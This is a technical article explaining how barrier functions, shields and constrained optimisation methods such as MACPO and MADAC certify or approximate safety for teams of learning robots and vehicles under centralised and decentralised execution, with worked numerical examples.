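# Certified safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning under centralised and decentralised execution

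## What a safety certificate proves, and what changes with several agents

A safety certificate is a mathematical object whose conditions, once checked, prove that a controlled system never enters a dangerous state. One main kind, the barrier function, comes from control theory and suits machines that move continuously. Another, the shield, comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and suits systems with finitely many states. Researchers use both kinds with controllers that learn by trial and error, because learning alone doesn't guarantee safety. Most of the theory concerns a single learner, but warehouse robots, drones in a swarm and cars at a junction act in groups, and any of them can endanger the others. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains such groups, and certifying the result means extending single-agent proofs to a setting where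 some of their assumptions fail.

### One learner, and several

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small Pac-Man game as its example, in which the agent earns 100 points for reaching the food, loses one point on every other step, and must avoid the ghost.

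Avoiding the ghost is a separate requirement that the reward does not enforce. An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions, and a trained policy with a high average reward may still take one occasionally.

In a Markov game, N agents share one environment. The joint state s = (s₁, …, s_N) collects the states of all agents and anything else relevant in the environment, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) collects their choices. The probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends on the whole joint action. Each agent may have its own reward; in the cooperative case they share one. Control theorists describe the same setup in continuous time. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, stack the agents' states into one vector **x** and their inputs into another, **u**, and describe the team by a single equation, d**x**/dt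 = F(**x**, **u**), plus a disturbance term.

Safety here means that something bad never happens. Liveness is a separate property, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as a robot reaching its goal. A robot that never leaves its charging station is safe, but it doesn't satisfy liveness if its goal is elsewhere.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state. Suppose the state changes as ds/dt = f(s, u), where u is the action that a given policy chooses. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, state the three conditions that h has to meet:

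1. h(s) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
2. h(s) < 0 at every dangerous state.
3. Wherever h(s) ≥ 0, the system moves so that dh/dt ≥ −α(h(s)).

Here α is a class-K function, meaning that it is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. The third condition limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero, where h may not fall at all.

The proof is short for the common choice α(h) = ch with a constant c > 0. Multiply h by e^(ct). The product changes at the rate e^(ct)(dh/dt + ch), which is nonnegative by the third condition, so the product never decreases and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−ct). If h starts positive, it stays positive, and the trajectory never reaches a dangerous state, where h is negative. Some other choices of α let h reach zero, but h cannot decrease further there under the third condition. To cover trajectories that begin exactly on the boundary, the theorem that Garg and colleagues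 quote also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary and that the policy be Lipschitz continuous (small changes in state cause proportionately small changes in action). The set where h ≥ 0 is then forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts in the set leaves it.

Checking a condition at each state separately can prove safety for all future time, without simulating any trajectories. The check must cover every state with h ≥ 0, because the system could leave the set through a single boundary state where the condition fails. The conclusion also holds only as far as f describes the real machine. The certified set is usually smaller than the set of states that look harmless. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash, so h must already be negative there.

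So far the policy has been fixed. A *control* barrier function relaxes the third condition by requiring only that some available action satisfy it at each state. Any sufficiently smooth policy that always picks one of those actions has the same guarantee. This makes the idea attractive for learning, because the designer can prove a property of the machine and leave the policy open.

Learning algorithms mostly work in discrete steps, and for them the third condition becomes

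h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) h(now), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

After k steps h is at least (1 − λ)^k times its starting value, so it never turns negative. If λ = 0, h may not decrease at any step, while λ = 1 lets it fall to zero in a single step. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) gives the same condition with the opposite sign convention, where safe means h ≤ 0. It recommends the discrete form for reinforcement learning because the condition can be evaluated from recorded transitions, without derivatives. The discrete form constrains only the sampled instants, so safety between them needs a separate argument.

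### From condition to safety filter

For many machines the action enters the dynamics linearly: dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, and a small optimisation problem turns it into a run-time program. Let u_nom be the action that the learned policy proposes. The safety filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all available actions u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

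This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter outputs the closest action that meets the condition. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) points out that this action is unique because the objective is strongly convex.

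Suppose a robot is driving along a straight track towards a wall, and a policy sets its speed u directly. If h is the distance to the wall in metres, then dh/dt = −u, and choosing α(h) = 0.5h makes the condition u ≤ 0.5h. Two metres from the wall, the cap is 1 m/s, so the filter reduces a policy output of 3 m/s to 1 m/s and leaves an output of 0.6 m/s unchanged. The cap shrinks with the distance, so the robot slows down near the wall and never touches it. A controller that acts ten times a second gets the same cap from the discrete form with λ = 0.05, since h falls by 0.1u in each step.

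Most real machines are commanded by force or acceleration, which makes distance alone a poor barrier function. The running example of Kushwaha and Biron is a cart that balances a pole and must stay within p_max of the middle of its track. With the signs used here, its barrier function for position is h = p_max² − p², which changes at a rate of −2p times the cart's velocity. The motor force does not appear in that rate, so in continuous time a filter that relies on this h alone cannot use the force to satisfy a condition on it.

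For the robot on the track, a better choice of h subtracts the stopping distance from the distance to the wall. This gives h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and b the strongest possible braking. At 4 m/s with brakes of 2 m/s², the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and h is the distance that would then remain between it and the wall. Under full braking h stays constant, so as long as h ≥ 0, at least one action always satisfies the condition.

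Designers cannot always arrange that. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the quadratic program may have no solution when safety constraints and actuator limits conflict. The filter then has no safe action to send, and the invariance proof no longer applies. Recursive feasibility rules this out by guaranteeing that a filter that finds a safe action now will find one at every later step. A hand-made barrier function needs a separate proof of this property, which is rarely as short as the one-sentence proof in the stopping-distance example.

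### Shields

A shield does the same job by enumeration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) models the environment with a finite abstraction and treats safety as a game. The abstraction is coarse, but it must allow everything the real environment can do. In the game, the environment chooses the system's next observation and the system chooses an action. The system wins if the play stays in safe states forever. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can guarantee a win.

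Computing that region takes a simple loop, which Goodall and colleagues set out for the Markov decision process:

1. Let W be the set of all safe states.
2. Remove from W every state in which each action has at least one possible successor outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The loop ends because the number of states is finite. Every state left in W has an action whose possible successors all lie in W, so a controller that takes only such actions never leaves W. From any state that the loop removed, no choice of actions can rule out an eventual exit. The final W is called a fixed point because another pass would not change it. In each state of W, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in W. It can give the learner a list of these actions before each decision, or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. Because the designer computes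 the table before training, the agent is safe both during and after learning, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes for the standard construction.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A state records the water level and how long the valve must still keep its current setting. W starts with all states at levels from 1 to 99. The first pass removes any state at 98 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for another second, since 2 more litres could fill the tank. The second pass removes states at 96 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds. Opening the valve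 at 94 litres could lead to one of these removed states, at 96 litres with two seconds to go, while from 93 the worst case is 95. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, several seconds before a simple overflow alarm would react. The same reasoning at the bottom of the tank keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The full game has 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it forbids, some environment consistent with the abstraction would give that action a nonzero chance of ending in a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. Barrier filters have no such property in general. In the track example, the cap of 0.5h slows a robot that could have driven faster and still stopped, because someone chose 0.5 as the coefficient. However, a shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy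 of its finite model. The construction counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the system, so if the real tank fills at 3 litres per second even once, the proof does not cover what follows.

### Who decides at run time

Both constructions have one decision-maker, which reads the state and sets the action. A team can divide that role in several ways. Garg and colleagues call a system centralised if one node collects information from all agents and decides for each, decentralised if every agent decides from local information without communicating, and distributed if the agents also exchange messages. They add that the literature has no consensus on the terms "decentralised" and "distributed", and cite work described as "fully decentralized" in which agents communicate over a changing network.

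Learning researchers instead distinguish between training and execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts methods by whether both phases are centralised, both are decentralised, or only training is centralised. The last type, centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE), is the most common. At execution, agent i draws its action from a distribution that depends on its own observation oᵢ, written aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | oᵢ). During training, a critic, Q(s, a₁, …, a_N), estimates future reward from the joint state and all the agents' actions, but the agents don't use it at execution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives these formulas, also allows for permitted communication at execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the idea of CTDE "quite vague" and applies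 the term to any method that uses information or coordination in learning that the agents will lack at execution.

From here on, execution is centralised if one controller sees the joint state and chooses or corrects all actions together. It is decentralised if each agent chooses its own action from its own information. A decentralised guarantee that relies on messages between agents must state that as an extra assumption. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) describes how a team's policies are trained, but doesn't specify how their actions are processed before they reach the motors. If a team trained under CTDE has all its actions passed through one joint quadratic program, its execution is centralised.

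### What a team brings

Some safety requirements stay the same when there are several agents. Whether an agent stays clear of a fixed obstacle or below a speed limit depends only on its own state, so if the agents do not push or pull on each other, each can use its own single-agent certificate. Garg and colleagues call these local properties and contrast them with global ones, such as keeping a distance between agents or keeping a communication network connected. Three things change for global properties.

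Computation limits how large a team one central controller can handle, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. A robot on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions, but four such robots have 100 million joint positions, which a shield for the whole team would have to enumerate. Qin and colleagues reject a barrier function of the joint state for large teams because of this growth, and because such a function does not fit a team whose size varies.

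The second change is that whether an agent's action is safe depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots face each other on the same track, and h is the gap between them minus the required distance. Then dh/dt = −(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are each robot's speed toward the other. With h = 2 and the same α as before, the safety condition is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. If the second robot stands still, the first may advance at up to 1 m/s. If the second advances at 1 m/s, the first must not advance, and if the second advances at 1.5 m/s, the first must back away at 0.5 m/s or faster.

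An inequality like this, which involves the actions of two agents, is a pair condition. A central filter imposes it on both speeds at once. Separate filters require a prior agreement on how much of the constraint each robot is responsible for, called its responsibility share. Shields have the same problem in discrete settings. If two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, either may enter while the other waits, but they may not both enter. Separate lists of permitted moves for each robot cannot express this rule, so they must either forbid one robot to enter the cell or risk a collision.

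Finally, each agent may know only part of the state. The quadratic program requires the value of h(x), and the shield requires the current state of the game. If a shelf blocks a robot's view, the robot may be unable to supply either, even if it has the right formula in memory. Qin and colleagues give each agent its own barrier function, hᵢ(sᵢ, oᵢ), which depends on that agent's state and on the states of the neighbours it observes. They prove that if every agent starts with hᵢ ≥ 0 and satisfies its own three conditions throughout, the team stays safe without a central controller. But the rate of change of hᵢ depends on the neighbours' motion through the rate of change of oᵢ. Agent i can see only part of that motion and controls none of it, so whether it satisfies its own conditions still depends on its neighbours.

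## Choosing which guarantee to claim

Barrier functions and shields support the strongest safety claim, that the system never enters a dangerous state. Most algorithms for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning offer weaker guarantees. Li and Azizan (2024) observe in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that these algorithms largely limit an average cost and do not guarantee safety at every moment. A team of agents can stay within such a limit and still have accidents. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost measures.

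### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

| Claim | Who or what it covers | For how long | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step, on any path | The team, if the certificate covers the joint state; otherwise one agent or one pair | Forever, from any certified starting state | Covered if the certificate exists beforehand and a filter or shield applies it to every action |
| Violation with probability at most δ | Whatever event δ refers to: one step, one pair or the whole team | The stated horizon | Covered only if the bound also holds for the policies in use during learning |
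| Expected total cost at most d | Each agent or the team, depending on whose cost has the budget | An average over episodes, often with later steps discounted | Covered in theory at every policy update, for some algorithms |
| No bound, few failures observed | The tested team in the tested conditions | The length of the tests | Sometimes measured, never guaranteed |

The every-step claim suits limits that a machine must not exceed even once. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. They add that such constraints are hard to learn, so designers often enforce them with an external safety filter.

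If every pair of robots is guaranteed not to collide at any step, the whole team is guaranteed to have no collisions between robots. Probabilistic guarantees weaken as the number of pairs grows, because the risks add up. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so limiting each pair's collision risk to 0.1% per episode only limits the team's risk to 4.5%. Risk also accumulates over time, so an independent 0.1% risk at each step becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 steps. A probability bound therefore means little unless readers know which event and period it covers. The same is true of certificates learned from samples and failure rates estimated from test episodes.

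A bound on the probability of at least one violation also bounds the expected number of violating steps. If an episode of T steps contains any violation with probability at most δ, the expected number of violating steps is at most δT. The reverse implication is much weaker. By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of violating steps is d, the probability of at least one violation is at most d, which is a useful bound when d = 0.05 but a trivial one when d = 1.

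The methods at the bottom of the table have good measured results but no bound. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer that corrects the team's proposed actions using a linear model of the next step. The layer's constraints are soft, meaning that the optimiser can breach them and incur a penalty, so the correction doesn't fail for lack of a solution. Violations fell sharply in the experiments, even during learning. Exact penalties can make soft constraints hold under mild assumptions, but the correction still depends on an approximate model. A simpler approach subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation. Du, Gou and Cai (2025) point out in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* that even the optimal policy for such a reward may violate the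 safety constraint, because other rewards can outweigh the penalty.

### Constrained Markov games

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with costs and budgets. In the cooperative version of Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, the agents share one reward, and each agent i has cost functions Cᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ) with budgets cᵢⱼ. The team looks for the joint policy π with the highest expected discounted reward J(π), subject to

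Jᵢⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢⱼ(sₜ, aᵢₜ) ] ≤ cᵢⱼ for every agent i and every cost j,

where γ < 1 is the discount factor. Each cost depends on the state and on the agent's own action, so the other agents affect it only through later states. Gu and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a car that runs a red light and causes a traffic jam, which becomes dangerous for others a little later. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let costs depend on the joint action, which makes it possible to charge two robots at the moment they both enter the same cell.

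Suppose each violating step has an undiscounted cost of 1, and the budget is an expected cost of 1 per episode. A policy with no violations in 90% of episodes and ten violating steps in each of the others meets the budget, because its expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. So does a policy with exactly one violating step in every episode. A warehouse that runs 200 episodes a day under the first policy will have violations in about 20 of them, and its operator can truthfully report that the constraint holds. Both policies would fail a 5% limit on the probability of any violation in an episode.

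Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts only 13% as much as one at the start, although it does the same damage.

A learner also has no incentive to stay under its cost budget if incurring more cost earns more reward. Du and colleagues trained two agents to reach their goals among two obstacles in episodes of 100 steps, with collisions counted as cost. During training, the average cost per agent settled near 0.01 per step with a budget of 1 and near 0.06 with a budget of 6, which is about the full budget over an episode in both cases.

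An expected-cost guarantee is the right choice for quantities that add up across episodes. For a delivery fleet, a ten-minute delay in one delivery is roughly equivalent to a one-minute delay in each of ten. Electricity bills and average network congestion add up in the same way. But the choice depends on the use as well as the quantity. A constraint on average energy consumption is sensible for controlling the fleet's electricity bill but doesn't protect a drone's battery well, because the drone can meet the average and still run out of charge and fall on one flight in ten. Collisions don't average out either, because safe episodes don't undo a crash. Alatur and colleagues motivate their costs with the example of cars at a junction, but any budget above zero in their model permits an occasional crash.

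### Lagrangian methods, and when duality fails

The usual way to train under a budget is to turn it into a price. For one cost with budget d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(d − J_c(π)), with λ ≥ 0,

where J_c(π) is the expected cost and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. After each round of training the algorithm changes λ by a step proportional to J_c(π) − d, so the price rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. In the warehouse example J_c equals d exactly, so the price stays where it is and training has no incentive to reduce the accidents. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early application of this method to cooperating agents with common cost constraints.

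For one agent, the method relies on strong duality. For each Lagrange multiplier, the learner finds the policy that maximises L, and D is the lowest of these maximum values. Strong duality means that D equals the best reward available within the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues explain the finite case using the discounted frequency x(s, a) with which a policy visits state s and takes action a. Reward and cost are linear in x, as are the conditions that make x achievable, so the problem is a linear program.

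Alatur and colleagues show that agents who randomise independently can lose this property. Their counterexample has two agents, a single state and two actions. If both agents choose action 1, the team receives a reward of 3. If both choose action 2, it receives 4 but incurs a cost of 1. If they choose differently, it receives 2. The cost budget is ½. Independent agents do best when each chooses action 2 with probability √½, about 0.71. They then choose it together half the time, which uses the whole budget, and receive an average reward of about 3.09.

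The Lagrangian gives a different result. When the multiplier is below 1, both agents should choose action 2, which uses twice the budget. When it is above 1, both should choose action 1. At exactly 1 the two options tie, and D = 3.5. A learner that adjusts the multiplier step by step will alternate between the two, and if training stops while both agents are choosing action 2, the team deploys a policy that exceeds the budget.

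A central controller could achieve 3.5, at an average cost of exactly ½, by flipping one fair coin and sending both agents the same action. Independent agents cannot share a coin flip, and mixing two joint policies in which the agents act independently generally produces one in which their actions are dependent. The Lagrangian method may therefore be sound for a team under centralised execution but fail for the same team when each agent samples its own action.

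Some theorems appear to contradict this. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) and the later *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) both prove strong duality for cooperating agents with partial information, using a minimax theorem that needs a convex and compact set of policies. The two-agent game can be checked by hand, so any such theorem must rely on a policy class or an assumption that excludes it. Before using one, a designer should check whether it allows the agents to randomise jointly. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) assumes that each robot's problem has no duality gap, whatever the other robots do. A known sufficient condition is that each robot can always satisfy the shared constraints with some margin. The paper calls this condition too strong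 for its setting and leaves weaker ones to future work.

Alatur and colleagues keep the team within its safety budget without using Lagrange multipliers. Their agents start from a joint policy within budget, and each computes its best policy change that keeps the team within budget while the others keep their policies fixed. Only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy. The process repeats until no agent can gain more than a small ε by changing alone within budget, which makes the joint policy an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof covers finite games in which a single potential function tracks every agent's gains, including all teams with a shared reward. If the agents have to learn the game from samples, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε³ when they can query a simulator at any state. Without such a simulator, and with exploration that also stays within budget, it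 grows as 1/ε⁵ under further assumptions.

### MACPO: updating one agent at a time

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), the method of Gu and colleagues, limits how far the agents' policies may move in each update. The difficulty is that agent i's cost also depends on what the others learn. Gu and colleagues prove that if the team changes from π to π̄, agent i's new expected cost is at most

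Jᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π̄ᵢ) + νᵢ Σₕ D(πₕ, π̄ₕ).

Here Lᵢ estimates how agent i's own policy change affects its cost, assuming that the team visits each state as often as before. D measures how much an agent's behaviour has changed, as the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new action probabilities in any state. The coefficient νᵢ equals 4γ·max|Aᵢ|/(1 − γ)², where Aᵢ is the amount by which an action raises expected cost above the policy's average. The last term bounds how much all the agents' policy changes could raise agent i's cost by altering how often the team visits each state.

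An update then runs as follows:

1. Put the agents in a random order.
2. Compute how far the first agent may move before the bound of some other agent would exceed its budget.
3. Within that radius, and subject to its own cost bound, choose the policy that most improves the team's estimated reward, minus a penalty for distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next agent, counting the slack that earlier agents have already used.

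The theorem guarantees that, at every update, the team's expected reward does not fall and every agent's expected cost stays within its budget, so it covers training as well as the final policy. But the proof requires the current policy to be within budget already. The pseudocode allows an unsafe starting policy, and the theorem does not cover the updates that bring such a policy within budget.

The exact procedure would also be very slow. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent is 0.5 below its budget and keeps its own estimated cost constant, the whole team's total divergence is limited to about 0.000013 per update. A budget of zero would in principle turn the limit on average cost into a ban on violations, but it leaves no slack, so no agent could change its policy.

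The algorithm that people actually run therefore departs from the theorem in several places:

- It limits the average divergence over sampled states, because computing the maximum over all states is intractable.
- It replaces reward and cost with linear approximations, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
- It estimates advantages with neural networks trained on sampled episodes.
- It shortens each step until the sampled constraints hold, and if the approximate problem has no solution, it takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

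The theorem's policies also take the full state as input, whereas those in the pseudocode use each agent's observation. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) concludes that practical updates do not guarantee safety on every trajectory because of sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches. Even the exact theorem would not guarantee this, since it bounds an average. Garg and colleagues likewise say that constrained multi-agent learning has safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

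Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, which combines the one-at-a-time updates with Lagrange multipliers. It keeps each new policy near the old one by clipping the ratio of their action probabilities, which avoids the computationally heavy second-derivative matrix that MACPO uses. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian needs less computing time on most hard tasks but does not guarantee that hard constraints are met. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, with five random seeds per task, both algorithms started from unsafe policies and quickly brought costs to zero or nearly zero. These measurements are encouraging, but they belong in the bottom row of the table.

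### MADAC: asking for safety at every step

Li and Azizan replace the budget with the condition h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step, where h measures how far the current state is from a violation. As with the car one metre from the wall, a state can satisfy this condition and still be beyond saving. They therefore define a safety value for each joint policy, the lowest discounted value of h along the path that follows. It satisfies

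V(s) = γₕ min{h(s), V(next state)}, with 0 < γₕ < 1,

and is nonnegative exactly when the policy keeps the team safe forever from s. Discounting does no harm here, because multiplying h by a positive number never changes its sign.

Each agent learns a safety policy, trained to raise V, and a task policy, trained to earn reward. The task policies may choose only joint actions that lead to states where V ≥ 0, from which the safety policies could always take over. Outside the safe region, the task policies copy the safety policies. Agents update in turn, each holding the others' current choices fixed. With four agents and ten actions each, a round of updates compares 40 options per state instead of 10,000 joint actions.

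With this saving, the method may certify a smaller region than the team could achieve together, because the safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. For example, two robots carrying a table may be safe only if both switch from the left route to the right, but neither has a reason to switch alone. Li and Azizan prove that, within the region the algorithm finds, the team stays safe forever and the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the reward alone without breaking the shared constraint. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact calculations, and agents that all see the joint state.

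Li and Azizan's practical algorithm, the multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), approximates all this with neural networks and enforces V ≥ 0 through Lagrange multipliers. They state that the strict convergence guarantees do not in general carry over to MADAC. They compared it with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two algorithms without safety constraints in six settings of the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five seeds each. Each setting split the joints of one simulated robot among two to four agents. HalfCheetah, for example, had to run fast without exceeding a speed of 2.5 or tilting its torso by more than 0.3.

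MADAC's training curves show much higher rewards than those of the two constrained methods it was compared with, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, with equal or fewer violations. MAPPO-Lagrangian was as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but violated the constraints more often on the two harder robots. MACPO struggled to reach zero violations even on HalfCheetah, although Gu and colleagues had reported zero cost on their own HalfCheetah tasks, where the danger was hitting obstacles. MADAC itself violated the speed limit heavily early in training, before it learned to slow down, so these results don't show that it can learn safely. Because the agents in every setting are parts of a single body, the comparison also doesn't test whether separate robots can keep their distance from each other.

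## Enforcing safety with one central controller

Under centralised execution, single-agent barrier theory applies to a team unchanged, because a team with one controller is a single system with a larger state. The certificate is a function of the joint state, the filter corrects the joint action, and the invariance proof holds for any number of agents. However, this approach requires more computation and makes the team depend on one computer and its communication links.

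### The joint quadratic program

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, write the program for disc-shaped robots that move among circular obstacles in a walled arena. In the simpler version, each robot i sets its own velocity uᵢ. Let hᵢⱼ be the distance between the centres of robots i and j minus the distance they must keep, and let nᵢⱼ be the unit vector that points from j to i. Only the relative velocity along that line changes the distance, so dhᵢⱼ/dt = nᵢⱼ·(uᵢ − uⱼ). Obstacles and walls work the same way, except that they don't move. With a constant gain α, so that α(h) = αh, the filter solves

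minimise Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ,nom‖² over all available joint actions, subject to

- nᵢₒ·uᵢ ≥ −αhᵢₒ for every robot i and obstacle o,
- nᵢw·uᵢ ≥ −αhᵢw for every robot i and wall w,
- nᵢⱼ·(uᵢ − uⱼ) ≥ −αhᵢⱼ for every pair of robots i and j.

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three robots have 3 pair conditions, twenty have 190, and a swarm of 1,024 would have 523,776. For twenty robots in a square arena with two obstacles, the program also has 40 obstacle conditions and 80 wall conditions. A central filter can leave out many of these conditions. With the gain, speed limit and margins that Gadipudi and colleagues use, two robots whose centres are more than about 2.4 metres apart satisfy their pair condition whatever their velocities. The number of conditions that matter therefore grows with the square of the team size only when most of the robots are close together.

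With so many constraints, it isn't obvious that any joint action satisfies them all. For robots that set their velocity, standing still always does. If every uᵢ is zero, each condition reduces to 0 ≥ −αh, which is true wherever h ≥ 0. Gadipudi and colleagues use this fact to prove that the filter always has a solution, and they extend the proof to discrete control steps of length Δt. Distance is a convex function of the robots' positions, so a linear estimate of the next distance is never too high, and

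h(next) ≥ h + Δt·(dh/dt) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h.

With a gain of 3 per second and steps of 0.05 seconds, no barrier can lose more than 15% of its value in one step. The proof covers every obstacle, wall and pair of agents at once, and it holds for any policy, including one that is still being trained.

The program can be solved by hand for two robots on a line. The left robot is at position 0, the right robot is at 1.5, and they must stay at least 1 apart, so h = 0.5. With a gain of 1, the condition is u₂ − u₁ ≥ −0.5, where u₁ and u₂ are the velocities of the left and right robots. Their policies output +1 and −1, so u₂ − u₁ = −2, which is 1.5 below the required minimum. The objective is the sum of the squared corrections, so an equal split minimises it. Two corrections of 0.75 give 1.125, whereas a single correction of 1.5 gives 2.25. The filter therefore sends +0.25 to the left robot and −0.25 to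 the right one.

The equal split comes from the objective, not from the safety condition. If the left robot carries a heavy load, a designer might weight its correction three times as heavily in the objective. The filter then sends +0.625 to the left robot and +0.125 to the right robot, which backs away. The equal and weighted solutions both meet the condition exactly, so a central filter can give some robots priority without a new safety proof.

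Engineers have used this kind of program on real robots for years. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a remotely accessible laboratory where a central filter corrects users' commands as little as possible before the robots execute them. In one demonstration, ten robots swapped positions under the filter. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) gives a version for robots that set their acceleration, each with its own limit, and uses it as the starting point for a decentralised method.

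### Robots that cannot stop at once

A robot that controls only its acceleration cannot stop instantly once it is moving. Gadipudi and colleagues handle such robots by applying the barrier condition to ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, because its rate of change, unlike that of h, depends on the acceleration. But a robot can have h ≥ 0 and ψ < 0, for example while coasting towards an obstacle, and there may be no acceleration within its limits that meets the condition. They therefore let the filter violate the conditions at a high penalty. They claim no discrete-time guarantee for these robots, although they recorded no collisions in training.

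The remedy is the one that worked for the single robot and the wall, which is to build the stopping manoeuvre into the barrier. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, do this for cars on a shared road. Their backup policy brakes every car as hard as possible to a standstill while steering it along its own route. For each lane boundary and each pair of cars, B(x) is the smallest safety margin that would occur from the next step onwards if all cars followed the backup policy from joint state x. The central filter may choose any joint action for which

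B(next) ≥ (1 − λ)B(now)

holds for every lane boundary and every pair.

The proof of recursive feasibility relies on the fact that all cars braking together satisfies every condition at once. If they all start braking now, they follow the path on which the filter has already computed B, so no B can fall. Braking together also satisfies every condition in the next state. The theorem assumes that the cars move exactly as the model predicts and start from a state where braking would keep them all safe. It applies only at the sampling instants.

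The predicted margins depend on the controls in a nonlinear way, so the optimisation problem is no longer a quadratic program, and a solver may fail to find the best answer. Safety doesn't depend on finding it, because any joint action that meets the conditions is safe. Xu and colleagues solve a linearised version, check the result against the exact conditions and repair it up to three times. If the result still fails the check, the filter switches the cars involved to braking.

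### A central shield

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends the shield construction to teams. One shield monitors the joint state and corrects the joint action. The paper's example is a corridor of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each agent can move left, move right or stay.

1. **Abstraction.** The designer describes the environment as a finite automaton that keeps only what matters for safety. In the corridor that is the signed distance between the two agents, which is −1 at the start.
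2. **Synthesis.** The designer writes the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and translates it into another automaton. The product of the two automata is a safety game like the one for a single agent, except that the team chooses a joint action. Solving it in advance gives the winning region.
3. **Correction.** At run time the shield passes on any joint action that keeps the game in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible. If blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to move left, the shield makes both stay.
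4. **Penalty.** Each agent whose choice the shield replaced receives a negative reward, here −1 for orange, so that the learning algorithm can take the unsafe choice into account.

The shield concentrates its correction on one agent, whereas the quadratic program spreads it over both robots. Neither choice affects the guarantee.

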